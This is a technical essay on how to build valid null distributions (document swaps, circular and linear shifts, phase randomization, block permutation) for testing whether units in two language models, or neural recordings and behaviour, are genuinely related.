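Suppose two units are active only at the first token of each document, in a dataset of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Their correlation is 1. After a document swap, first tokens still line up with first tokens, so the correlation is also 1 in every surrogate and the p-value is 1. A token shuffle misaligns nearly all of the active tokens, which puts the real correlation more than 3,000 standard deviations above chance.

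The general rule follows from averaging $r_p$ over all permutations. Each of the second model's documents is equally likely to land opposite document $d$, so the expected value of $b_{p(d),t}$ is $\bar{b}_t$, the second unit's average activation at position $t$ over all documents. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r_p] = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\bar{a}_t\,\bar{b}_t.$$

The null is centred on the correlation that position alone produces between the two units. In the earlier example, where each unit was active at a random half of the first 100 tokens, that correlation is 0.47. The units' real correlation is also 0.47, so it is not unusual under this null.

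Which result is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that both models have a unit for the start of a text, the pair is a true match, but the swap cannot confirm it because every document has its first token in the same place. If the claim is that both units respond to the same content, the swap correctly rejects the pair. Most claims about shared features are about content, so keeping position is usually the better default, with a separate category for units that depend on position.

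A rule from neuroscience that a null should have mean zero would rule out the document swap for such units. But a permutation p-value does not require a zero mean, only that the real score be equally likely to take any rank. The mean does matter when a researcher reports how far a match exceeds chance.

Suppose the two first-token units are also both active at the same 100 tokens elsewhere in the text. Their real correlation is still 1, and the swap null is centred on 0.990. The difference is 0.01, which looks negligible although the units agree perfectly on everything after the first token. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, rescale scores in a way that avoids this. They take a high quantile $c$ of the null and the real score together, and replace a real score $s$ by

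$$\max\left\{\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right\}.$$

With $c$ at about 0.990, the pair gets a calibrated score of 1, and it would get about 0.5 if the units shared only half of the other 100 tokens. For the pure first-token pair, $c$ is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Leaving first tokens out of the correlation is simpler and gives a sensible answer for the mixed pair too.

### Permuted and mismatched inputs in recent studies

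In many studies, each row of the activation matrix represents a whole text, prompt or image instead of a token. Permuting the rows is therefore a document swap, even when it is just called a permutation test. Gröger and colleagues use this method to compare vision and language models, and explicitly assume that the inputs are exchangeable.

Their scores compare whole representations, and most have a null mean above zero for reasons unrelated to position. One score, the share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averages $k/(n-1)$ for unrelated models given $n$ inputs, or 0.01 with 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs. For measures built from correlations between all pairs of coordinates, the chance level is higher in wider models. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to pick the best score from. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects,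 the apparent trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for these global measures, but agreement on nearest neighbours remained.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same null. It applies one permutation to all layers of a model, which keeps the dependence between layers, and searches again for the best pair of layers in each surrogate. The models also agreed on which inputs are linked in a network spanning the whole dataset, but agreement weakened when the distances between linked inputs had to match as well.

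Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, bring the test closer to single features. For language models, they average a middle layer's activations over all tokens of a text and train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the averages. They find the one-to-one matching of two models' features that gives the highest total similarity. For the null, they permute one model's texts or images and redo the matching. The unpermuted score was thousands of standard deviations above the null mean.

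That result is strong evidence against complete independence, but it gives little idea of how good the matches are. The score pools thousands of features, so its null distribution is very narrow, and moderate agreement on topic would be enough to exceed it. Averaging over tokens also removes information about where in a text a feature is active, so the test can support the claim that two features respond to the same texts, but not that they respond to the same words.

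*One Adapter Pair per Model* uses mismatched inputs to set a baseline. In one experiment, it translates an activation from another model into the activation space of Qwen2.5-7B, where an existing tool describes it in words and then reconstructs an activation from the description. The reconstruction's cosine similarity with Qwen's own activation is 0.820 to 0.848 when the inputs are the same, depending on the source model, and about 0.33 when they are different. The paper treats the value for different inputs as zero when it calculates how much information survives, and reports 91.6 to 96.1 percent of what Qwen's own activations achieve.

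The mismatch replaces one activation vector with another, so there is no sequence of tokens to preserve. It also gives a single average for each source model instead of a distribution over surrogates, so it provides a baseline but no p-value. The baseline is well above zero, probably because activation vectors in one layer share a large common component that the cosine does not subtract. A mismatched input on the same subject would presumably give an even higher baseline.

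A second control in the same paper shows that deliberate mismatches can underestimate chance accuracy, because they exclude accidental matches. A classifier assigns the verbal descriptions to nine categories, such as mathematics or toxicity, and is right for 95.3 percent of descriptions of Qwen's own activations. When the researchers deliberately paired descriptions with the wrong categories, its accuracy was 0.7 percent. Guessing would give 11.1 percent, and so would randomly permuting the labels, because one label in nine would still be correct. The underestimate is large with nine categories but negligible with thousands of documents.

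Permuting samples is not a document swap if the samples come from one continuous recording. In *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence*, Wang, Hu and Zhang (2026) compare magnetic recordings of brain activity with text embeddings. They cut the recordings into 3-second stretches, each tied to one word, and build their null by shuffling which brain sample goes with which text sample. People hear or read several words in 3 seconds, so neighbouring stretches overlap. If overlapping stretches enter the test as separate samples, they are not exchangeable, and the procedure has the same weakness as a token shuffle.

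## Circular and linear shifts in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often have one continuous recording of an animal and no separate documents to swap. They usually shift a neuron's activity in time relative to the animal's behaviour instead. This misaligns the two sequences but keeps the internal order of each.

### Place cells and grid cells

Shifting is standard practice in research on how animals navigate. A place cell is a neuron that fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A grid cell fires in many places that form a triangular lattice. For each cell, researchers record the animal's path and the cell's spike train, which is the list of times at which it fired. They then map where the cell was most active.

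To identify grid cells, *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* rotates the spatial autocorrelation of each cell's activity map and checks whether it matches the unrotated version better at 60 and 120 degrees than at 30, 90 and 150. The difference is the cell's grid score. A map with a few random patches of activity can also have a high score, so the score must be compared with a null distribution.

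The obvious null, which gives every spike a random time, breaks up the bursts in which many neurons fire. Suppose a cell that ignores location fires three bursts of ten spikes in a session. The animal hardly moves during a burst, so the cell's map has three bright spots. Thirty spikes at random times scatter over the whole map, so the real map looks far more localized than any surrogate. *3D Hippocampal Place Field Dynamics in Free-Flying Echolocating Bats* uses random spike times in one test, but because this can destroy bursts, it adds a second test that shuffles the animal's position relative to the spikes.

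Shifting the whole sequence preserves the bursts in a cell's activity. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* shifts each cell's activity along the animal's path by a random interval and moves whatever runs past the end of the session to the beginning. It does this 1,000 times per cell, with shifts ranging from 30 seconds to 30 seconds less than the session length. *Spatial maps and oscillations in the healthy hippocampus of Octodon degus* follows the same rule with 100 shifts per cell. *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex* calls circular shifting "a standard method for determining score thresholds" and draws shifts between 0.5 and 0.95 times the recording's length.

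These studies exclude short shifts because an animal moves little in a second or two. A shift that short leaves the cell's map nearly unchanged, so the surrogate keeps most of the relation being tested. *Burst Firing and Spatial Coding in Subicular Principal Cells* allows any shift from zero to the full length, which makes its test slightly less sensitive.

Some studies pool the surrogate scores of all cells to set one threshold. In *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, a cell must score above 0.468, the 95th percentile of 115,000 surrogate scores, to count as a grid cell. Cells with few spikes have noisier maps, so they probably pass a pooled threshold more often by chance. Pooling language model units of different sparsity has the same weakness.

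The size of the shift also determines which hypothesis is tested. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* describes a test of whether neurons fire together at precise moments. For each neuron in each trial, the method draws a separate random amount, up to $\Delta$ in either direction, and shifts all of the neuron's spikes by that amount. If $\Delta$ is small, two neurons that both become more active halfway through a trial still do so in the shifted data, so only precise timing can make the real data differ from it.

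This method moves neurons separately because it tests the relation between them. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* does the same when testing for replay, in which place cells fire again in an order that matches a path through space. One of its nulls circularly shifts each cell's spike counts by a different amount within each event, which breaks the order across cells but hardly changes each cell's own statistics.

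A long shift destroys every relation between firing and place. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* argues that such a null can show that a cell has spatial tuning, but not that its firing forms a particular pattern. A cell with a few irregular firing fields might pass this test without being a grid cell. The paper therefore resamples the spike trains in a way that keeps some of their spatial correlation. Of 3,780 maps, 758 passed its full selection procedure.

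### Mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) showed how many false correlations a large recording can produce. Meijer averaged the firing of 40,010 neurons, from 58 mice passively viewing images, over one-minute bins and correlated it with the price of Bitcoin at the time. At the 5 percent level, 70.5 percent of the neurons had a significant correlation, compared with 4.9 percent for a sequence of random numbers. After a Bonferroni correction, 34.7 percent were still significantly correlated with the Bitcoin price, because the correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the wrong spread of the null distribution in each test.

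Both firing rates and prices drift slowly. When Meijer filtered out price changes slower than 0.3 cycles per hour, the number of significant neurons dropped sharply. The long bins were not the main cause, since 60.1 percent of neurons were still significant when he counted spikes in 500 random windows of 300 milliseconds.

He then compared three nulls:

| Null distribution | Neurons with a significant correlation |
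|---|---|
| Shuffling the price over time | 41.5% |
| Prices from 1,000 other periods | 5.6% |
| Linear shift of the price past a 50-minute window | 4.2% |

The shuffle test treats minutes as independent, just as the ordinary test does, so its lower figure probably doesn't mean it handles drift better. Meijer doesn't specify whether the shuffle test counted only positive correlations. If it did, it would have missed many of the negative ones. The other two nulls keep the price's slow movements and give figures close to the expected 5 percent.

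Slow drift can also come from the equipment. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that moves and loses a neuron after 100 trials. If a stimulus happened to appear mostly on the left in those trials and mostly on the right afterwards, the neuron would seem to respond to stimuli on the left.

### The jump where the ends meet

Number the positions in a sequence from 0 to $n-1$. A circular shift by $s$ steps replaces $y$ with

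$$y^{(s)}_t = y_{(t+s)\bmod n}.$$

A linear shift compares a central segment of one sequence with segments of the same length from the other, and never joins a sequence's end to its start. The table shows how circular shifts, linear shifts and phase randomization compare on the earlier checklist. Phase randomization is a related method that shifts each of the sequence's component waves by a random amount.

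| Property | Circular shift | Linear shift | Phase randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and sparsity | Kept exactly | Nearly kept, since each segment has slightly different values | Destroyed |
| Autocorrelation | Kept except across the join | Kept | Kept as if the sequence were a loop |
| Co-activation | Kept if all units move together | Kept if all units move together | Correlations kept if all units get the same phase changes, but shared silence lost |
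| Position | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Word identity | Agreement between models destroyed | Agreement between models destroyed | Destroyed |
| Topic | Agreement destroyed if the shift is longer than the passage | Agreement destroyed if the shift is longer than the passage | Destroyed |
| Alignment | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |

A circular shift test assumes that every rotation of the sequence is as probable as the original. Harris calls this property cyclo-stationarity. It is stronger than stationarity because the first and last values of a stationary sequence can be very different, and a rotation puts them side by side.

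Suppose two unrelated quantities change so slowly that each traces nearly a straight line during the recording, like short segments of Yule's sine waves with independent random starting points. Such a wave is stationary, because the recording is equally likely to catch any part of it. The correlation between the two lines is close to 1 or −1. Now rotate one of them by a fraction $u$ of its length. It becomes a line with a jump in the middle, and the size of the correlation falls to about

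$$|1-6u(1-u)|.$$

A rotation by a tenth of the recording gives a correlation with an absolute value of 0.46, and a rotation by half gives 0.5. Fewer than 2 percent of rotations give an absolute value above 0.95. A test that ignores the sign would therefore give a significant result at the 5 percent level almost every time, even though the two quantities are independent.

Harris tested this failure in the simulations he had used for session permutation. Each of the 1,000 runs had 10 cells recorded over 200 trials. Each cell's firing rate was the sum of gradual steps up or down, two per session on average, and slowly varying noise. The behaviour was either a two-valued block variable that switched every 50 to 70 trials or a continuous variable that drifted like the cells. A linear regression predicted the behaviour from the cells, although the two were unrelated. Circular shifts inflated the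 false-positive rate much more than linear shifts did. Harris lists circular shifting among several methods, including phase randomization and cross-validation, that gave false-positive rates of up to 100 percent.

Cross-validation failed as described earlier for randomly split brain recordings. When Harris chose the held-out trials at random, the unrelated cells appeared to help predict the behaviour in every simulation. Holding out continuous stretches of trials still gave false positives in 54 percent of simulations for the block variable and 92 percent for the continuous one. Training only on earlier trials reduced these rates to 1 percent and 61 percent, respectively. Holding out a long stretch protects against false positives only if the drift is short compared with the stretch, and in these simulations the drift could last for most of the session.

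### The linear shift test

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proved that a test without wrapping keeps the false-positive rate below a chosen level $\alpha$, provided one of the two sequences is stationary. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a number of shifts $N$, less than half the length $T$ of the recording.
2. Take the central segment of $X$, leaving out $N$ steps at each end.
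3. Compute its association $V_0$ with the simultaneous segment of $Y$. This can be a correlation or any other score.
4. Slide the segment of $Y$ by $s$ steps, for every $s$ from $-N$ to $N$, and compute $V_s$ each time.
5. Let $m$ be the number of values $V_s$ that are at least as large as $V_0$, including $V_0$ itself.
6. Reject independence if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$.

With $N=19$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is 1, so the unshifted score must exceed all 38 shifted ones. In the example with two nearly straight lines, sliding a segment along a line gives almost the same correlation at every shift, so the unshifted score is not exceptional and the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

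The test compares 39 scores, but it guarantees only that an unrelated pair comes first at most once in 20 times, not once in 39, because neighbouring scores depend on each other. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent and $Y$ is stationary, the scores $V_s$ form a stationary sequence, which we can imagine continuing forever in both directions. A position is a winner if its score is among the top $M$ within $N$ steps on either side. In any $N+1$ consecutive positions, the lowest-scoring winner is within $N$ steps of all the other winners, which score at least as high. If there were more than $M$ winners, the lowest one would not be in the top $M$, so there can be at most $M$.

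Each stretch of $N+1$ positions therefore contains at most $M$ winners. Stationarity makes every position equally likely to be a winner, including position 0, so

$$P(m\le M)\le \frac{M}{N+1}.$$

The bound cannot be lower for $N=19$, because if a score peaks once every 20 steps, one position in 20 has the highest value within 19 steps on either side. Harris also describes an approximate test, which rejects if $m \le \alpha(2N+1)$. It becomes valid as $N$ grows with the segment length fixed, but for small $N$ its false-positive rate can be nearly twice the chosen level.

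In Harris's two-state example, each series has 300 steps and moves to a random state with probability 0.1 at every step. Fisher's exact test, an ordinary test for association, usually found a relation even between independent series. The linear shift test with $N=19$ rejected independence in 10 of 1,000 simulations, where the guarantee allows 50. When the two series also moved to a shared random state with probability 0.1, the test detected the relation in 869 of 1,000 simulations.

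The false-positive rate was so low because the score between two unrelated series usually changes smoothly as one is shifted against the other. Its highest value often falls at one end of the range of shifts and seldom exactly at zero. A real relation between simultaneous values produces a sharp peak at zero. If the relation is less precise in time, the peak may be a few steps away from zero, and Harris recommends a larger $N$ so that the unshifted score can pass the test without ranking first.

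The results for the simulated cells were similar:

| Version of the test | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable | Real relations detected, block variable | Real relations detected, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.7% | 2.9% | 100% | 89% |
| Approximate | 4.2% | 5.1% | 100% | 91% |

The approximate version detected almost no additional real relations, so there is little reason to give up the guarantee. Harris also tried shifting the block variable, which is not stationary because every session starts in the same block. The false-positive rates were only 1.9 and 3.0 percent, but the proof does not cover this case.

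The guarantee requires leaving some data out of the score. A test at the 0.001 level needs an $N$ of at least 999, which excludes 1,998 steps of $X$. Removing autocorrelation before a linear shift test cannot add false positives and may help the test detect real relations. Harris found that this step is unsafe without the shift, because a fitted autoregressive model left slow trends in the simulated data and an ordinary test still gave too many false positives.

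Excluding short shifts, as the grid cell studies do, can produce too many small p-values, and the counting argument also gives a limit on how many. Suppose all rotations of a 20-minute session are equally probable, and the null includes only those at least 30 seconds away from the real alignment. If two rotations each score higher than every rotation at least 30 seconds away from them, they must be less than 30 seconds apart, so such rotations make up at most 2.5 percent of the session. If the score changes slowly, up to about 2.5 percent of unrelated cells could score higher than all 1,000 surrogates and get a p-value of 0.001. This matters little at a 5 percent threshold, but a lot at the strict thresholds needed for a search over many units.

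### Phase randomization

Phase randomization also aims to keep autocorrelation while destroying alignment. It starts by writing the sequence as a sum of waves. For an odd number of steps $n$,

$$y_t = \bar{y} + \sum_{k=1}^{(n-1)/2} A_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{n}+\theta_k\right),$$

where $A_k$ is the size of wave $k$ and its phase $\theta_k$ determines where the peaks fall. The surrogate keeps every $A_k$ and replaces every $\theta_k$ with a random angle. If the sequence is treated as a loop, its autocorrelation depends only on the $A_k$, so the surrogate has exactly the same autocorrelation. The method can produce any number of surrogates from one short recording.

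Treating the sequence as a loop causes the problem that Harris found. If a recording starts low and ends high, the loop has a jump where the ends meet, which takes many fast waves to reproduce. These waves combine to form the jump in the original sequence, but changing their phases spreads them over the whole recording as rapid fluctuations. The surrogate then predicts slow behaviour worse than the original, which makes the test too lenient. A variant that permutes wavelet coefficients, which describe brief waves at different times and scales, did better in Harris's simulations but still gave substantially more false positives than the linear shift.

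Phase randomization also does not preserve sparsity. A single spike is a sum of waves of equal amplitude that all peak at the same position and cancel everywhere else. When their phases are randomized, the waves no longer cancel, and the spike becomes low-level noise along the entire sequence.

If a unit has value 1 at 100 of 100,000 tokens and 0 elsewhere, its phase-randomized copy is non-zero at practically every token. The copy's values are roughly normal, with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.032, so nearly half are negative and the largest is only about 0.14. A sparse autoencoder feature could not produce this sequence, because such features never have negative activations.

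Losing sparsity makes the null lenient even though the variance is about right, because the chance correlations become nearly normal. If the active tokens come in runs of ten, as in the earlier example, the best of 16,000 unrelated candidates would typically reach a correlation of 0.03 in a surrogate but about 0.1 on the real data. More elaborate versions also preserve the original values, which keeps a sparse sequence sparse, but two sequences with the same values and autocorrelation can still have different patterns of runs.

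### Four nulls for speech and brain activity

In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared shuffling, circular shifting and phase randomization with a fourth method that uses real segments from the wrong part of a recording. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 121 people listening to an 876-second story. For each of eight speech features, such as loudness over time or when words begin, they trained a linear model to reconstruct the feature from the brain signals. They scored each reconstruction by its correlation with the actual feature, mostly in 5-second windows.

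The raw scores were misleading. One of the highest came from the loudness curve filtered to frequencies between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, which contains hardly any information about the speech. An almost pure wave is easy to predict because the model only has to match its timing. Each feature therefore needs its own null distribution.

For the unfiltered loudness curve, shuffling produced by far the narrowest null. Phase randomization gave a broad, smooth null. Circular shifting also gave a broad null, but its mean was above zero and it had a second peak at high correlations. Comparing the reconstruction with a real segment from elsewhere in the recording gave a null with a single peak and a mean near zero. Geirnaert and colleagues recommend this last method.

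They call their recommended null misalignment, and it resembles the document swap. Each surrogate is real speech, so its rhythm and autocorrelation vary as they would between stretches of a story, whereas a rotated or phase-randomized copy always keeps the spectrum of the original segment. Misalignment therefore tests whether the brain signal fits the speech the person heard more closely than it fits other speech of the same kind. However, the segments must be far enough apart. Optical measurements of blood flow in the brain, for example, change so slowly that even misaligned segments can give spurious correlations.

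Geirnaert and colleagues found that circular shifts produce too broad a null distribution, whereas Harris found that they produce too many false positives. These results are compatible because the errors have different causes. Harris's false-positive simulations contained no real relation that a short shift could preserve. The cells drifted over the whole session, and the jump where the end of the recording met the start made the surrogates worse predictors than the original. In the speech study there probably was a real relation, since people were listening to the story. The autocorrelation of loudness extends to about 2.5 seconds in each direction, so many rotations of a 5-second window remain partly aligned with the original. Those surrogates retain part of the real correlation, which widens the null and makes the relation harder to detect.

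A longer recording helps with both problems, because the join affects a smaller share of the data and more rotations are far from the original. Geirnaert and colleagues estimate that 100 roughly independent rotations of the loudness curve require at least 4.25 minutes of recording.

However, the average correlation over all $n$ rotations of one window is exactly zero, because each value in one sequence is paired with every value in the other once. The non-zero mean must have come from drawing short shifts more often than long ones, or from rotating a longer sequence before cutting it into windows. Drawing rotations of the window uniformly would give a mean of zero in expectation, even though the short shifts would still retain part of the real correlation.

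This weakens the check that Geirnaert and colleagues propose for any method, that the null must have a mean of zero because the hypothesis is no correlation. The mean is worth inspecting, since a non-zero mean can reveal surrogates that are still partly aligned, but it does not show whether the null has the right spread. Shuffling passes the check even though it is the most lenient of the four methods, and uniform rotations of two straight lines also pass while producing false positives almost every time. A valid null can also fail the check, as the document swap does for units that respond to token position.

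Geirnaert and colleagues also had no known answer to check the four methods against. They prefer misalignment because of the hypothesis it tests, not because they measured a lower false-positive rate. Harris's simulations are better evidence about false positives because he knew which signals were unrelated.

Misalignment needs enough separate segments to estimate the tail of the null. To reduce that number, Geirnaert and colleagues transform the surrogate correlations with Fisher's formula,

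$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

and fit a normal distribution with mean zero to the results. They take the variance from the surrogates, so it includes the effect of autocorrelation. Averaged over features and window lengths, the fitted correlation threshold was within 0.51 percent of the one from up to 100,000 surrogates. Three to five minutes of data were enough for accurate thresholds. The shortcut would be risky for sparse units, whose null distributions are skewed.

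### When circular shifts are safe

Circular shifts work well when the two ends of a sequence are nearly independent and the join has little effect on the score. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test with guaranteed control of false positives. The test rotates both sequences in every possible way and calculates the share of rotated scores that are at least as large as the real one. For a correlation, only the difference between the two rotations matters, so rotating one sequence through all its positions gives the same result.

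The guarantee requires both sequences to be stationary and uses two further quantities. The first, $\beta(\tau)$, measures how much the part of a sequence before a gap of $\tau$ steps depends on the part after it, and is zero if they are independent. The second, $\gamma(\tau)$, is the most that the score can change when someone replaces $\tau$ consecutive values in each sequence. Liang and colleagues add a small margin $\varepsilon$ to every rotated score before the comparison. If the sequences $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the resulting p-value satisfies

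$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha+2\beta_X(\tau)+2\beta_Y(\tau)$$

for any $\tau$ with $4\gamma(\tau)\le\varepsilon$. The gap must be long enough for the dependence to fade and short enough that replacing that many values hardly affects the score. No such gap exists for the two nearly straight lines, because the start of each line determines its end.

Rare units can also fail the second condition. If a unit is active on only ten tokens, all consecutive, replacing ten values can change its correlation with another unit from nearly 0 to 1. The bound then offers little protection, even if the text has millions of tokens and topics change quickly.

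Liang and colleagues simulated sequences of 100 steps and varied how quickly a drifting process stopped depending on its past. The test controlled false positives well when the process reset often and the score did not depend heavily on a few values. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 made no noticeable difference compared with omitting the margin, so the margin may be unnecessary in practice.

Liang and colleagues also studied a test for whether two sequences are jointly unusual at a particular moment, as when two gravitational-wave detectors register a signal together. The test compares that moment with every pairing of a time in the first sequence and a time in the second. If the sequences are assumed only to be stationary, the false-positive rate for a moment in the middle of the recording can be about four times the chosen level. Harris's approximate test can be wrong by a factor of two because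 it shifts one sequence, and the factor here is four because both sequences can shift. Near the ends of the recording, stationarity alone gives no useful guarantee.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust circular shifts. *Insights in neuronal tuning* compares several tests on simulated grid cells and on recordings from mice. In the simulations, a modified cyclic shift detected the most real relations without exceeding the expected false-positive rate. A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that readers might conclude that circular shifts are always safe. The modifications reduce the problem at the join, but the reviewer pointed out that the paper doesn't prove that they work or show when they fail.

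The favourable result is consistent with Harris's simulations if activity in the simulated grid cells is autocorrelated only over times much shorter than the session. The reviewer asked for simulations that compare the plain and modified shifts, ideally while varying one property of the data until a method that had worked begins to fail. The length of the autocorrelation relative to the recording would be a natural property to vary.

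## Shifting and block-permuting language model sequences

Researchers typically cut a corpus, usually made up of many separate texts, into context windows of equal length, run the model on each window separately, and store the activations end to end. The model carries no context from one window to the next, so the stored sequence only looks like one continuous recording, and the effect of a shift depends on how its length compares with the window's.

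### Short, long and whole-window shifts

Suppose each window holds 1,000 tokens from a single document, and neighbouring windows are unrelated. Two pairs of units from earlier examples show the effects of different shifts. The two medical units are active only in medical documents, each on its own random fifth of the tokens. The two early-token units are each active on a random half of the first 100 tokens of each window and inactive after that.

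| Shift | Correlation of the medical units | Correlation of the early-token units |
|---|---|---|
| None (real data) | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 100 tokens | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.47 |

A shift of 100 tokens still pairs nine tenths of the tokens with another token from the same document. Most of the agreement on topic remains, so a null that includes many such shifts is too broad for testing whether two units are related at all.

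A shift of 1,500 tokens removes agreement on topic by pairing every token with one from another document. It also pairs the first token of each window with the 501st token of another. As a result, the early-token units score well above the surrogate, even though all they have in common is that they tend to activate on early tokens.

A shift of $k$ whole windows, such as 3,000 tokens, changes the document but keeps the position within the window. It is a document swap that pairs window $i$ with window $i+k$, and it is valid under the same conditions. Wrapping is harmless here because the sequence already breaks at the end of every window.

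### How activations change along the context

Real activations also depend on position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on text from the Pile. At each position, they took the activation vectors from many sequences, scaled them to length 1, and estimated how many directions the vectors occupied. Their estimate is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine similarity between vectors from different sequences, so vectors spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions give an estimate of $k$. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each sequence.

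The autocorrelation, here the similarity between a token's vector and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, also varied noticeably with position. Lubana and colleagues compare this with a stationary surrogate, which they built by replacing the similarity at each lag with its average over positions. The surrogate illustrates what stationarity would look like, but it doesn't show how much variation to expect by chance.

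Lubana and colleagues describe the activations as having "pronounced non-stationarity". They also cite the finding that the previous 500 tokens explain up to 80 percent of the variance of a token's vector, but this is weaker evidence of non-stationarity, because a stationary sequence can be just as predictable. For example, in a stationary AR(1) process with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, the previous value alone explains 81 percent of the variance.

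These measurements are for whole layers, and some units in a non-stationary layer may still be stationary. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) comes closer to single units by counting active neurons. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to use few neurons at a time, far more neurons were active on the first few tokens of a sequence than later, and the number fell exponentially. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that activation vectors at the first position are generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that the reconstruction error of autoencoders trained on attention layers rises with position but is almost flat after 100 tokens. Leaving out the first 100 tokens of every window would therefore remove the sharpest changes, but probably not the steady growth that Lubana and colleagues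 measured.

A position effect in one model's unit does not invalidate a shift test if the other model's unit is stationary. The test fails when both units depend on position, because an arbitrary shift misaligns the two effects. This can happen even if neither unit's average activation changes with position. Suppose two independent units average zero at every position but vary only in the first half of each window. Their unshifted correlation has variance $2/n$, because both units vary at the same positions. Averaged over all shifts, the surrogate variance is only $1/n$.

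To use arbitrary shifts, a researcher can first subtract each unit's average at each position, taken over all windows, and then shift the adjusted sequence. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026), a paper on finding which of several time series leads the others, explains that shifting the raw sequence also destroys its relation to the variable being controlled for, which makes the test too lenient. In an application to financial markets, the correct procedure gave a p-value of 0.0175, about three times the one from shifting the raw sequence. However, subtracting averages does not equalize the variances across positions, so shifting by whole windows is safer.

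### Ninety-seven windows

The limited number of whole-window shifts sets a minimum p-value. A text of 100,000 tokens contains 97 full windows of 1,024 tokens, with 672 tokens left over. This allows 96 whole-window shifts besides the real alignment, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/97, or about 0.01.

The 96 shifts are enough to test one score, or the largest score over all units, at the 5 percent level. The result is significant if no more than three shifts give a score at least as high as the real one. Testing each of 98,304 neurons with a Bonferroni correction would take about two million windows, or two billion tokens.

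Permuting the windows removes this limit. There are 97! possible orders (about $10^{152}$), including the 96 shifts, and all of them keep each token at its original position within its window. Permuting is therefore better than shifting if the windows come from independent documents. Shifting by any number of tokens would also give more surrogates (99,327 here), but nearly all of them would misalign the positions.

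### Permuting blocks

Researchers can also cut a sequence into blocks shorter than a document and permute those. As in a joint token shuffle, all the units of one model move together. Each block keeps its internal order, so the surrogates keep some of the autocorrelation. With blocks of $b$ tokens, the variance of the correlation between two unrelated stationary units is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{block}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-(b-1)}^{b-1}\left(1-\frac{|k|}{b}\right)\rho_A(k)\,\rho_B(k).$$

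This is the earlier variance formula with the block length replacing the text length inside the sum. If $b=1$, the sum includes only lag zero, and the procedure is a token shuffle. The table shows how much of the true variance remains for three pairs of unrelated units in 100,000 tokens. The topic units have the same statistics as the medical units but respond to unrelated topics, and their text consists of separate 1,000-token documents.

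| Block length | Number of blocks | Both autocorrelations 0.9 | Both autocorrelations 0.99 | Two topic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 59% | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 95% | 57% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99% | 95% | 100% |

Blocks of 100 tokens are almost long enough for the fastest pair, but far too short for the topic units, whose autocorrelation lasts for the whole document.

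Longer blocks allow fewer surrogates. A hundred blocks have more orders than anyone could use, but five blocks, like five sessions, have only 120, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.008. Rarely active units limit the p-value even when there are many blocks, as they do in a document swap. If two units are active only in the same block, the p-value can't be much below $b/n$, which is 0.01 for blocks of 1,000 tokens in a text of 100,000.

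Block edges also cause errors. Each edge in a surrogate joins two tokens that were not neighbours in the text, and blocks of $b$ tokens separate a fraction $k/b$ of all token pairs at lag $k$. Blocks of 100 tokens cut about 9 percent of ten-token runs in two. Shorter runs make large chance overlaps rarer, so the null becomes more lenient.

Bhandari analyses a related test that reverses blocks in time instead of permuting them. If dependence lasts for $m$ steps, the block edges change the score by order $m/b$. Deleting the tokens around each edge makes the remaining blocks independent and restores the exact test. Removing 100 tokens between blocks of 1,000 would discard about 9 percent of the text.

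Permuting blocks shorter than a window also moves tokens to new positions in the window. The researcher can prevent this by exchanging only blocks that occupy the same positions in their windows.

### Choosing the block length

Statisticians have studied block length mainly for the block bootstrap, which draws blocks with replacement to estimate how much a statistic would vary between samples. Nordman and Lahiri (2014), in *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap*, give the trade-off for estimating a variance. With blocks of length $b$, the estimate has a bias of about $-B_0/b$ and a variance of about $V_0\,b/n$, where $B_0$ and $V_0$ depend on the data. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

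$$\frac{B_0^2}{b^2} + \frac{V_0\,b}{n}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad b = \left(\frac{2B_0^2}{V_0}\,n\right)^{1/3}.$$

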